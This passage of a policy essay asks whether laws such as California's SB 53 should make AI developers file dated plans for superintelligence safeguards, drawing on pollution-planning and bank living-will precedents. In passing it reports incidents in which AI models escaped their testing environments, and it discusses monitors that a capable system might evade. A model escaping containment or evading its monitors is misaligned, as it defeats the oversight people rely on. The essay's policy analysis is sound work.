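A frontier developer can avoid disclosure more easily under SB 53, because it can study the 2028 system privately and leave the results out of its framework. The public wouldn't see the results, but the company might still prepare. It would be more worrying if a company avoided the study because it didn't want a written record that the safeguards will take three years.

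Some preparation for superintelligence may pay for itself. A company that sells AI agents to businesses needs to monitor them anyway, and better monitors might win it customers. But if a company delays a training run because a monitor isn't ready, it bears most of the cost while everyone shares the benefit. For measures like that, developers probably belong in the bottom row, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case and the most demanding for a regulator. Officials have to judge whether the plan is good and then whether the company is following it.

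Food regulators struggled with both. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they just read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that violated them. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could generally check only whether staff followed the plan, because they lacked the training to judge its design. An AI regulator with the same weakness could confirm that a developer had run every test in its framework without knowing whether they were the right tests.

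### What pollution planning achieved

The best statistical evidence that planning laws can work comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring manufacturers to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but let them decide which changes to make and how much to cut. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether this worked by tracking just over 31,000 plants over time and comparing states.

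Total toxic releases, in pounds, fell further at plants subject to the planning laws than at other plants. Plants under the laws were also more likely to cut pollution at source, for instance by using less of a chemical. Bennear calls the effect "measurable" but gives no percentage in the paper's summary, so the result is better evidence that planning laws can change behaviour than of how much they do. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways that affected pollution, although following the same plants over time partly addresses this.

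The Massachusetts law is quite unlike SB 53. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a company had to analyse how it used toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less, which a state-authorised planner had to certify. The plans were confidential, and the company did not have to carry them out. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

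Nobody published the plans, so publication can't explain that result. Public data on the plants' releases may have added some pressure, but Massachusetts officials openly relied on self-interest, saying the planning would help facilities find reductions that "make economic sense for them". A factory that wastes less solvent, for example, spends less on it. AI developers will find some savings like that, but probably not among the safeguards that would delay their most valuable product.

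Research on related programmes suggests that checking what companies report also matters. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reports that state programmes which lowered the cost of prevention reduced releases, while the effect of monitoring programmes depended on whether regulators could verify plants' reports. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce good results, but probably not large or reliable enough to make planning the main tool of environmental protection. That should lower expectations for AI, since pollution is easier to measure than AI risk and cutting it often saves money.

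### Living wills for banks

Banking is a closer comparison, because regulators can reject a bank's plan. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large bank holding companies to plan for their own failure. Each company's resolution plan, or "living will", explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and without disorder. The companies submit their plans to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

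Banks at first had to file the plans every year, although the regulators sometimes allowed more time. The biggest banks filed first, in July 2012, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC found significant gaps in their plans. In April 2013 the regulators named five obstacles for the banks to address, including competing insolvency cases and the risk that trading partners would pull out of contracts. The banks filed again that October, and the regulators sent each bank comments in August 2014.

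After the next round, the regulators rejected five plans outright. On 13 April 2016, the two agencies jointly found that the plans from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). They gave each bank a list of deficiencies to correct by 1 October 2016.

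A bank that missed the deadline could face tougher rules on capital and borrowing, or limits on its growth and activities. If it still hadn't fixed the plan two years after those measures began, the agencies could make it sell parts of its business. The eight largest domestic banks all had to submit new full plans by 1 July 2017. The agencies were posting public sections of the banks' responses by 4 October 2016, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016).

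The bank requirement comes much closer than any of the AI laws to meeting the first section's tests. Banks had to name measures for an event that hadn't happened, outsiders judged whether those measures were adequate, and missing a deadline could have serious consequences. Unlike a fixed fine, a growth limit also hurts a bank more the more it plans to grow.

Judging credibility was partly a matter of opinion. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. The sanctions required both agencies to agree, so neither bank faced them. But the agencies agreed on the other six of the eight plans, including Citigroup's, which neither rejected. This suggests that the standard, though vague, was usable, if imperfect.

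### What the plans were worth in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three large American banks, failed in the spring of 2023. The plans available then came under an FDIC rule that covers the insured bank and is meant to help the FDIC take it over. The plans that regulators rejected in 2016 belonged to other banks and came under Dodd-Frank instead, so the 2023 failures did not directly test them.

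Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022. In the public section of the *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022), the bank wrote that it believed the plan would permit "an efficient and orderly resolution". It failed about three months later, on 10 March 2023. The FDIC needed about four months to review a plan, so nobody had yet judged whether the bank's belief was reasonable.

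The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) describes how little SVB's plan helped. The plan did not list potential buyers for the whole bank or explain how the bank would communicate in a crisis. The FDIC division that handles failed banks got access to it only on 9 March, the day before SVB failed. Signature had not filed a plan because its first was not due until June 2023.

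The FDIC shares the blame for this. It suspended the filing requirement in November 2018 while it considered changing its rule, and restored the requirement for the largest banks in January 2021. Without the suspension, SVB would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. When filing resumed, 22 banks had the same due date, and the office reviewing their plans was understaffed. A planning law can fail because the regulator is unprepared, even when companies file on time.

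First Republic is a rough comparison, because it had filed its third plan by then. The FDIC sold it on the day it failed, 1 May, but took 16 days to sell SVB and eight to sell Signature. FDIC officials told the agency's Office of Inspector General that SVB's plan was immature because it had not been through several rounds of review, and that this made the bank harder to resolve. But First Republic had been losing deposits since 10 March, so officials had seven weeks to prepare for its failure. They had one day's warning that SVB might fail and two days' warning for Signature. The extra time may explain more of the difference than the better plan does.

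Work the FDIC had finished before the failures was the preparation that most clearly helped. Its lawyers had drafted templates for a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs after a failure, and it had a programme for finding executives, so it set up bridge banks for SVB and Signature quickly. Both bridge banks then lost deposits and value, which is why the FDIC's Travis Hill thinks a bridge bank is generally an outcome to avoid. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Hill says the aim should usually be to sell a failed bank over a weekend.

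Even the planners for the biggest banks missed a serious obstacle. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls spring 2023, when Credit Suisse collapsed, the first real test on a larger scale of the international rules for failing banks that governments wrote after 2008. Credit Suisse was one of the world's most important banks, and officials had spent more than a decade preparing for a failure like this. One of their main tools was a bail-in, which makes a bank's bondholders absorb its losses. According to Hill, officials found during the crisis that American securities law could have created legal challenges to a bail-in.

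FDIC officials have drawn different lessons from the 2023 bank failures. When the agency strengthened its rule in 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register that the failures had underscored the importance of advance planning. In 2025 Hill, then acting chairman, waived the parts of that rule that required banks to analyse hypothetical failures, which he called speculative, and to meet a credibility standard, which he called "highly subjective". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that the FDIC intends to make the waivers permanent. Dodd-Frank has a separate credibility standard, which the agencies used in 2016.

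Hill would rather test a bank's capabilities than read its plans. A list of key employees goes out of date, for example, so he thinks it is more useful to test whether the bank could produce an accurate one on the day it fails. Similarly, an AI regulator would learn more from testing whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model than from reading a description of the monitor. But testing doesn't replace the power to reject a poor plan, because finding out that a bank is unprepared does little good if nobody can make it improve.

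### Planning without past failures

No study separates the effects of the features in these laws, but comparing them helps.

| Planning duty | Who can read the plan | Who judges whether it is good | What happens to a weak plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts toxics law | State officials and a certified planner | The planner | The planner can refuse to certify it |
| Meat safety rules | Inspectors | Inspectors, though few had the expertise | The plant can be in violation |
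| Bank plans under Dodd-Frank | Regulators; the public sees a short section | Two federal agencies | A deadline to fix it, then limits on the bank |
| SB 53 | The public, apart from redactions | No official body | Usually nothing |

Expert review looks more important than publication. Massachusetts got results from plans the public never saw, and the large banks had to revise theirs because regulators sent specific criticisms and a deadline. Where reviewers lacked time or expertise, as with fish processors and SVB, companies could leave bad plans in place. Companies' self-interest also accounted for much of what pollution planning achieved, and a regulator can't count on it when safety requires delay.

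Publication may still help outsiders notice when reviewers are failing. The public could see that SVB's confident statement came in its first plan, but couldn't have known from the statement that the full plan lacked a list of buyers.

All of these planners could also learn from past failures. The chemical safety rules followed the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The FDIC had been dealing with failed banks since 1933, and after 2008 regulators knew many of the ways a large bank's collapse could spread. They still expected far more warning than they got in 2023. No company has lost control of a superintelligent system, so people planning for one have no such failures to check their guesses against. They can study smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but a safeguard that would have stopped those agents might not stop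 a far more capable system.

A living will also depends on someone else being able to take over. When SVB failed, the FDIC replaced its management, protected its depositors and sold the business within weeks, even though SVB's plan was poor. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no institution strong enough to take over. A developer's plan would have to prevent that failure, and regulators might not get a second chance to improve it.

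On current evidence, no reviewer could honestly certify that a given set of safeguards would contain a superintelligent system. A reviewer could still check whether a company had built the monitor it described, and whether that monitor caught today's models when they misbehaved. The reviewer could also notice that a company had allowed seven months for safeguards that take 18 months to build.

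## Is it too early for the law to require a plan?

A law written now might force companies to prepare for the wrong thing. Some people who take superintelligence seriously therefore think governments should first make companies produce evidence, then add duties once it is clear what works.

### The case for gathering evidence first

The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 built its advice on this idea. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described an "evidence dilemma", a term they took from an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose measures that don't work or aren't needed. If it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

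The group proposed designing early laws to produce evidence. Companies would disclose more, outside researchers would get access to models, and developers would report incidents. Legislators could then use this evidence to write better laws. This approach had particular appeal for the risks closest to superintelligence. The group listed loss of control among the risks for which evidence was growing but unclear, and noted that some experts thought such harms were decades away while others thought they could arrive within months.

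Rules can also become outdated quickly. In the nine months between Newsom's veto and the group's report, developers began to get large gains from giving models more computing power while they answer, not only while they train. A law that tied every duty to the size of the training run would already have been less well targeted. SB 53 still uses training compute to decide which models it covers, although it also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning.

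Bommasani and colleagues counted forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and did not recommend waiting for a disaster. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. One of their case studies shows the danger of delay. The internet's early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The government prosecuted the student but didn't address the underlying weaknesses, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, those weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. The group thought the chance to set good rules for AI might also pass, and wrote that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people most worried about AI were right.

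Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, later led *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a study of how California should put SB 53 into practice, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues restated the dilemma that responding too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They still favoured letting companies design their own safety practices, since the companies have much of the expertise, while government checks their claims. But they called SB 53 a first step and listed recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to deal with.

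Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie study and has since joined OpenAI, applied a stronger version of the argument to automated AI research in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in February 2026. He took the stakes seriously. At the low end, he thought automation might bring noticeably better models every month or two, rather than every three or four months, the pace at the time. At the high end, he thought it could lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest.

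Ball noted that the United States had no safety standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, and no testing requirements for AI systems that other AI systems had engineered. He still opposed imposing such standards then. He doubted that officials could design them well, and thought an attempt would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable, so rules written early might leave out the best tools.

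Ball was more worried that nobody checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. He compared this to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. His example was the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, which the two sides argued over in public because no trusted body could settle it. He proposed private expert organisations, overseen by federal agencies, that would check developers' claims and advise government on the effects of automated research. An insurer could require such a check before covering a developer, so the checks might not need a new law. Ball acknowledged that they could become too expensive for new companies, that the industry could capture the checkers, or that the checks could become a formality.

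Ball's proposal would fix a weakness in SB 53, but it would not by itself produce a plan. The hypothetical developer's ten-line framework does not mention its 2028 system, so checkers would have nothing to check about that system. Ball also suggests regular reports on automated research, which would help more because officials could learn how quickly the developer was approaching that system.

### Why others want to prepare now

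In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI models could not carry out multi-day programming or research tasks on their own. Fifteen months later, Chan, Winter and colleagues reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

The paper has 22 authors, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz also signed it. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

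The group expects AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. According to METR's measurements, the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. The group tentatively forecasts that if this trend continues, AI could by mid-2028 carry out research projects that take people months.

Its larger concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper models this with a quantity *A*, the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort, and *A* grows at a rate proportional to

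A^(λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. With an earlier study's averages (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 17 months. The hypothetical developer would still be building its tier-4 safeguards at that point, since it needed 18 months to build them.

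The 17-month figure could easily be wrong. An explosion requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. The earlier study's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would gradually fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues add that they don't know the best way to measure *A*.

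The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and computing power. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, software improvements alone may not cause an explosion. Training runs that last three months or more could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

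They conclude that governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. This accepts much of the evidence-first argument, since legislators would still wait for evidence before imposing the strictest measures. They also recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

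In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies also called for action, signing an open letter that asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the letter and were not sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They also thought it was unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

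Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to prepare. They would define in advance when automated research becomes too risky, and encourage companies that cross that threshold to move resources into safer work. They recommend only measures that are cheap, or that would be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Without preparation now, they write, their approach to pacing "will be impossible to implement". They share many of Ball's doubts about regulation, which makes their support for early preparation more persuasive.

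### What evidence does SB 53 produce?

If legislators are supposed to have evidence before they require a plan, they should be able to learn from SB 53's disclosures how close companies are to automating their research and whether those companies are ready for it. The table shows what each kind of disclosure could add to that evidence, based on AGORA's copy of the act.

| Evidence | What it could show about superintelligence | Who sees it |
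|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's preparations, if it chooses to describe them | The public, apart from redactions |
| Report on a new model | Risks the company found in a model it is releasing | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Risks from AI that is already doing research inside the company | Office of Emergency Services staff who need to know |
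| Critical safety incident report | Failures of control that meet the act's definition | The Office, which can pass it on; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
| Whistleblower report | Dangers or violations that the company has not disclosed | The Attorney General or federal authorities; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |

The internal-use summaries are the most relevant, but also among the hardest for policymakers to use. The act expressly lets the Attorney General and the Office send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the Governor and the federal government. It gives no such permission for internal-use summaries, and requires the Office to limit access to those with "a specific need to know". The Office might decide that an official drafting new legislation has such a need, but legislators have no clear right to see the summaries.

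There are good reasons to keep a detailed account of a company's weaknesses secret, since a hacker or competitor could exploit it. But the state could publish anonymised findings, as the act already requires for incidents. Because there are only a few large developers, the state would have to be careful that readers couldn't work out which company each finding came from.

The summaries may not contain much of what legislators need anyway. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help officials estimate whether an explosion is likely. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research. SB 53 requires none of this, so a company's summary can leave out figures on automation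 entirely.

Some of the best public data on automation has come from companies that chose to publish it. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to measure this share, and would not require it to publish the next figure if that figure were embarrassing.

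Whistleblowers could fill some gaps, but the act's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds an automated research system but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and having no plan for superintelligence is probably not illegal.

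### When would evidence lead to new duties?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent developments relevant to the act and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But section 22757.14 requires recommendations on only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before they start training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check that it applies.

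If the Department learned that AI was doing all of one company's research, it would have to consider whether 10^26 operations was still the right threshold for a frontier model. But the act would not require the Department to consider whether the company should have additional duties. It also doesn't specify a level of automation, or any other finding, that would oblige the legislature to act.

California has moved towards stronger rules anyway. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations from a review he had ordered in September. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the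 development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The framework resembles Ball's proposal, although Ball wanted federal oversight.

Supporters of the evidence-first approach can reasonably claim this as a success. Fourteen months after signing a disclosure law, the Governor proposed much more, in response to better-documented dangers. But the proposals came from an executive order, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. At least some of those incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, became public without SB 53. A governor with other priorities could have ignored the same evidence, and the legislature still has to turn the recommendations into law.

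How long this takes matters as much as whether it happens. Newsom asked for the expert group's report in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect about 15 months later, in January 2026. If another law took as long, and companies then needed 18 months to build the safeguards it required, the process would take 33 months. To have the safeguards ready for a system expected at the end of 2028, legislators would have had to begin by the end of March 2026. That month, AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, by the company's count. The much more striking figure of 26% came five months later, when it was too late to begin.

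This calculation is rough because the legislature could pass an emergency law in weeks, some safeguards may take much less than 18 months, and careful companies will start preparing before the law requires it. The answer depends heavily on when the system arrives. If it were expected at the end of 2040, legislators could wait until March 2038 and still be on time, and would probably write a much better law. The evidence-first approach therefore makes most sense to people who think superintelligence is far away. People who expect it within a few years cannot wait for evidence and still have time to act on it, unless somebody prepares in the meantime.

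### What uncertainty rules out

Critics who say the law should require a plan may be making any of three demands. Uncertainty is a strong argument against one of them but a weak one against another.

| Demand | What the law might tell the hypothetical developer | Does uncertainty defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed technical solution | "Prove that your safeguards will control the 2028 system." | Yes, for now |
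| A conditional plan | "State what you will do if your monitor fails its trials." | Only if the plan is too rigid |
| A commitment to produce a plan by a date | "Submit your plan for the 2028 system by June 2027." | No |

Nobody can currently supply a detailed technical solution. If a law required one before a company could go ahead, honest companies would have to stop and others would be tempted to claim more than they knew. Some critics would welcome a halt, but they should argue openly for a ban instead of calling it a planning requirement. Ball's argument also applies in full, because officials would have to decide whether an untested solution to an unsolved problem was good enough.

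A conditional plan requires less knowledge. A company can promise not to start a training run if its monitor misses more than a stated share of planted attacks, even if it doesn't yet know how to build a better monitor. The company may still choose the wrong test or the wrong response. Karnofsky made this complaint about Anthropic's old policy, and companies' promises can entrench bad rules just as laws can. That is a reason to let companies revise their conditions as they learn, rather than to have no conditions. But a company can use the same freedom to drop a condition just before it becomes hard to follow.

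To justify requiring a developer to commit to having a plan by a set date, legislators need only believe that the system might arrive roughly when the developer expects and that preparing for it will take time. They don't need to know which safeguards will work. Singer and his Carnegie colleagues trust companies to design safety practices because the companies have the expertise. If they do, it is reasonable to ask them to apply it to the systems they are trying to build. A developer that spends billions of dollars based on its forecast can hardly say the forecast is too speculative to plan around.

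Such a commitment would also produce the kind of evidence the California group wanted. Suppose the hypothetical developer worked on its plan for six months and reported that it had no way to monitor an AI system that understood how the monitor worked. Legislators would learn this in June 2027, early enough to fund research or consider a delay, whereas SB 53 lets the company keep such a finding to itself.

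Planning early has drawbacks. Safety staff would spend time on a document when they could be testing current models, and if the system arrived in 2035, much of their work would be out of date. Better AI tools may also make planning easier later, as Ball's argument suggests. These drawbacks are small compared with reaching the end of 2028 with an 18-month job still to start. A more serious problem with requiring a plan early is that a company could submit a few pages of good intentions on the due date, and uncertainty would make it harder for a reviewer to show that the plan was inadequate.

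## What would a dated requirement need to contain?

If a law set only a due date, a company could comply with a few pages of good intentions. Legislators would need to decide which capability the plan is for, when it is due, what it must contain, how good it must be, who judges it, what happens if it is missing or rejected, and when the company must revise it. Existing laws address each of these in part, but not adequately.

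| Part | What existing law supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power and revenue in the state laws; the company's own next risk tier under the EU Code | A named capability, defined the same way for every company |
| Due date | Yearly reviews; a forecast for the next tier under the Code | A deadline worked back from a forecast |
| Contents | Ten subjects in the state laws; a high-level account of next-tier safeguards under the Code | A schedule for building the safeguards |
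| Standard | None in the state laws; under the Code, "state-of-the-art" frameworks and risks that the company itself finds acceptable | A standard that the company does not write |
| Reviewer | The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks | Somebody with a duty to accept or reject the plan |
| Consequence | Fines; EU powers to restrict models on the market | A limit on research or training when a plan is missing or rejected |
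| Revision | Yearly reviews; published reasons for material changes | Approval before a company weakens its plan |

### Which capability starts the clock?

The state laws use computing power and revenue to decide who must write a framework. Neither measure shows how close a company is to superintelligence. A better trigger is the point at which AI can run a company's research without human staff, because progress could then become too fast for people to supervise. Companies already forecast when this might happen. IFP, the think tank that assessed the AI employees' open letter, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

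Progress towards recursive self-improvement is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, proposes that developers publish how they track it. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, objected in a critique with the same title that nobody has agreed how to measure such progress, so a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone yet. Khan also found that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

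Legislators could avoid part of this problem by choosing a sign of automation that outsiders can check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work AI now does, could only supplement that figure. An examiner could compare the computing figure with the company's records. A company might still lower the share by running large experiments that people had designed, so the law would need to define the share carefully.

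Congress could also draw on the wording of an existing bill. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

ARI's blueprint comes closest to giving outsiders a real say over safety frameworks, but it would not produce a plan for a system that is still two years away. ARI wants every standard to be based on what models can already do, not on hypothetical capabilities. This lets examiners test existing models, but a company could meet every standard without describing its plans for the next few years.

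A dated requirement therefore needs a due date based on a forecast, and a backstop that makes the plan due almost at once if measured automation reaches a set level first. If legislators had set that level at 25% of a company's research, Anthropic would, by its own measure, have reached it in August 2026.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this figure, which was about 0.91 for GPT-4. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

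That makes perplexity a possible alarm, though a company could learn little from it about what to plan for. It also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki concedes. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure perplexity is the right metric for pacing AI but thinks it is much better than computing power alone.

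The law must also cover companies that California's revenue test misses because they sell nothing yet. ARI would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

### When is the plan due?

A company needs time to build its safeguards, and before that somebody needs time to review the plan. If A is an early date from the forecast, B is the time to build and R is the time to review, the plan is due on

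D = A − B − R.

An "early" date here means a low percentile of the forecast, such as the date by which the company thinks there is a 10% chance the system will have arrived. If B and R are right, a company that works to this date runs a 10% risk that the system arrives before the safeguards are ready. If it worked to the median date, the risk would be 50%.

For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. If the safeguards took 12 months to build and the review took three, the plan would be due 15 months before that target, in December 2026, a month before New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

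The answer depends heavily on the inputs, which are illustrative apart from OpenAI's target and METR's forecast.

| Case | A: early arrival date | B: time to build | R: time to review | D: plan due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | 12 months | 3 months | December 2026 |
| Safeguards are quick to build | March 2028 | 6 months | 3 months | June 2027 |
| Safeguards are slow to build | March 2028 | 18 months | 3 months | June 2026 |
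| The early date is six months before the target | September 2027 | 12 months | 3 months | June 2026 |
| METR's forecast, read as January 2032 | January 2032 | 12 months | 3 months | October 2030 |

In two of these cases, the June 2026 due date has already passed. A new law would need a catch-up rule for any company already late, such as a deadline 90 days after the law takes effect.

The first row treats OpenAI's target as the early date, which may be generous to the company. OpenAI has published no probabilities for March 2028, but if it thinks it has an even chance of meeting the target, its 10th percentile date must be earlier. Companies also often miss ambitious targets, so the system might arrive years later. Although an automated researcher would fall short of superintelligence, it is the right system to plan for because a company might have very little time to prepare for whatever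 that researcher builds.

A company could postpone the plan by forecasting a later date. Moving A from March 2028 to March 2030, for example, would give it two more years. To discourage this, the law could require the company to use the forecast it gives its board and relies on when buying computing power. Using the earliest date any executive mentions in public would be unwise, because executives would then stop mentioning dates. An independent panel could also set a latest permissible date after seeing several companies' forecasts, much as the EU's signatories have discussed combining their forecasts.

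Companies could abuse B in the same way. If a company claims that its safeguards will take two months, it gains ten months compared with the first row of the table. Reviewers could compare the claim with how long the company's earlier safeguards took. The law could also presume 12 months unless the company had good evidence for a shorter time.

Even an honest date will probably be wrong, but a late plan is a bigger problem than an early one. If the plan arrives a year too early, staff will have to rewrite the parts that have gone out of date. If it arrives a year too late, in December 2027, reviewers will finish in March 2028 and the safeguards will be ready in March 2029, a year after the system. The company could save a few months by building during the review, but that wouldn't close the gap. This is the main reason to use an early percentile, provided companies can revise their plans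 easily.

### What goes in the plan?

To rule out the empty answers that California's headings allow, a dated plan would need contents that somebody could later find to be true or false:

- the forecast, with its assumptions and the evidence that would change it;
- the safeguards the company expects to need, and the danger each one addresses;
- a schedule for building them, with the staff and computing power assigned to each;
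- a test for each safeguard, and the results so far on current models;
- the problems the company can't yet solve, and what it will do if they remain unsolved.

A developer might write, "By 30 June 2027, our monitor will catch 95 of 100 planted attacks by our current model." In July 2027, anyone with access to the results could check whether the monitor had met that target. A failure would show that the company was behind schedule, early enough to do something about it. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the company was safe, because the monitor might still fail against a far more capable model.

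IFP has outlined some of the subjects such a plan should cover. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. The guidelines would specify an unacceptable level of risk, what a company should do on reaching it, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to divide resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. IFP thinks planning matters more than following the guidelines to the letter. It wants CAISI to write them in advance but gives no date, and companies would not have to adopt them.

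A company can answer the oversight question with numbers. ARI would have companies report whether people can still step in before an AI system's work feeds into further research, and whether there is too much of that work to check properly. Suppose a company's AI systems make 10,000 changes to its research code a day, and it has 20 reviewers who can each examine 50. The company can check 1,000 changes a day, or 10%. In its plan, it would have to explain what protects it from a bad change among the other 9,000, or commit to hiring more reviewers or running fewer systems.

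Anthropic made a small dated commitment in November 2026. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to this and related safety work, and more than 100 others were to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress fell short by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The commitment therefore included measures, staff, a date and a consequence, but it covered only Anthropic's next model, and Anthropic alone would decide whether progress was good enough.

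If a developer published every detail of its plan, competitors could see when it expects its next advance, and hackers could see which safeguards are unfinished. But secrecy is easy to abuse. Khan warns that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could write its own framework and then withhold parts of it under exemptions "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes giving a regulator the full text and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

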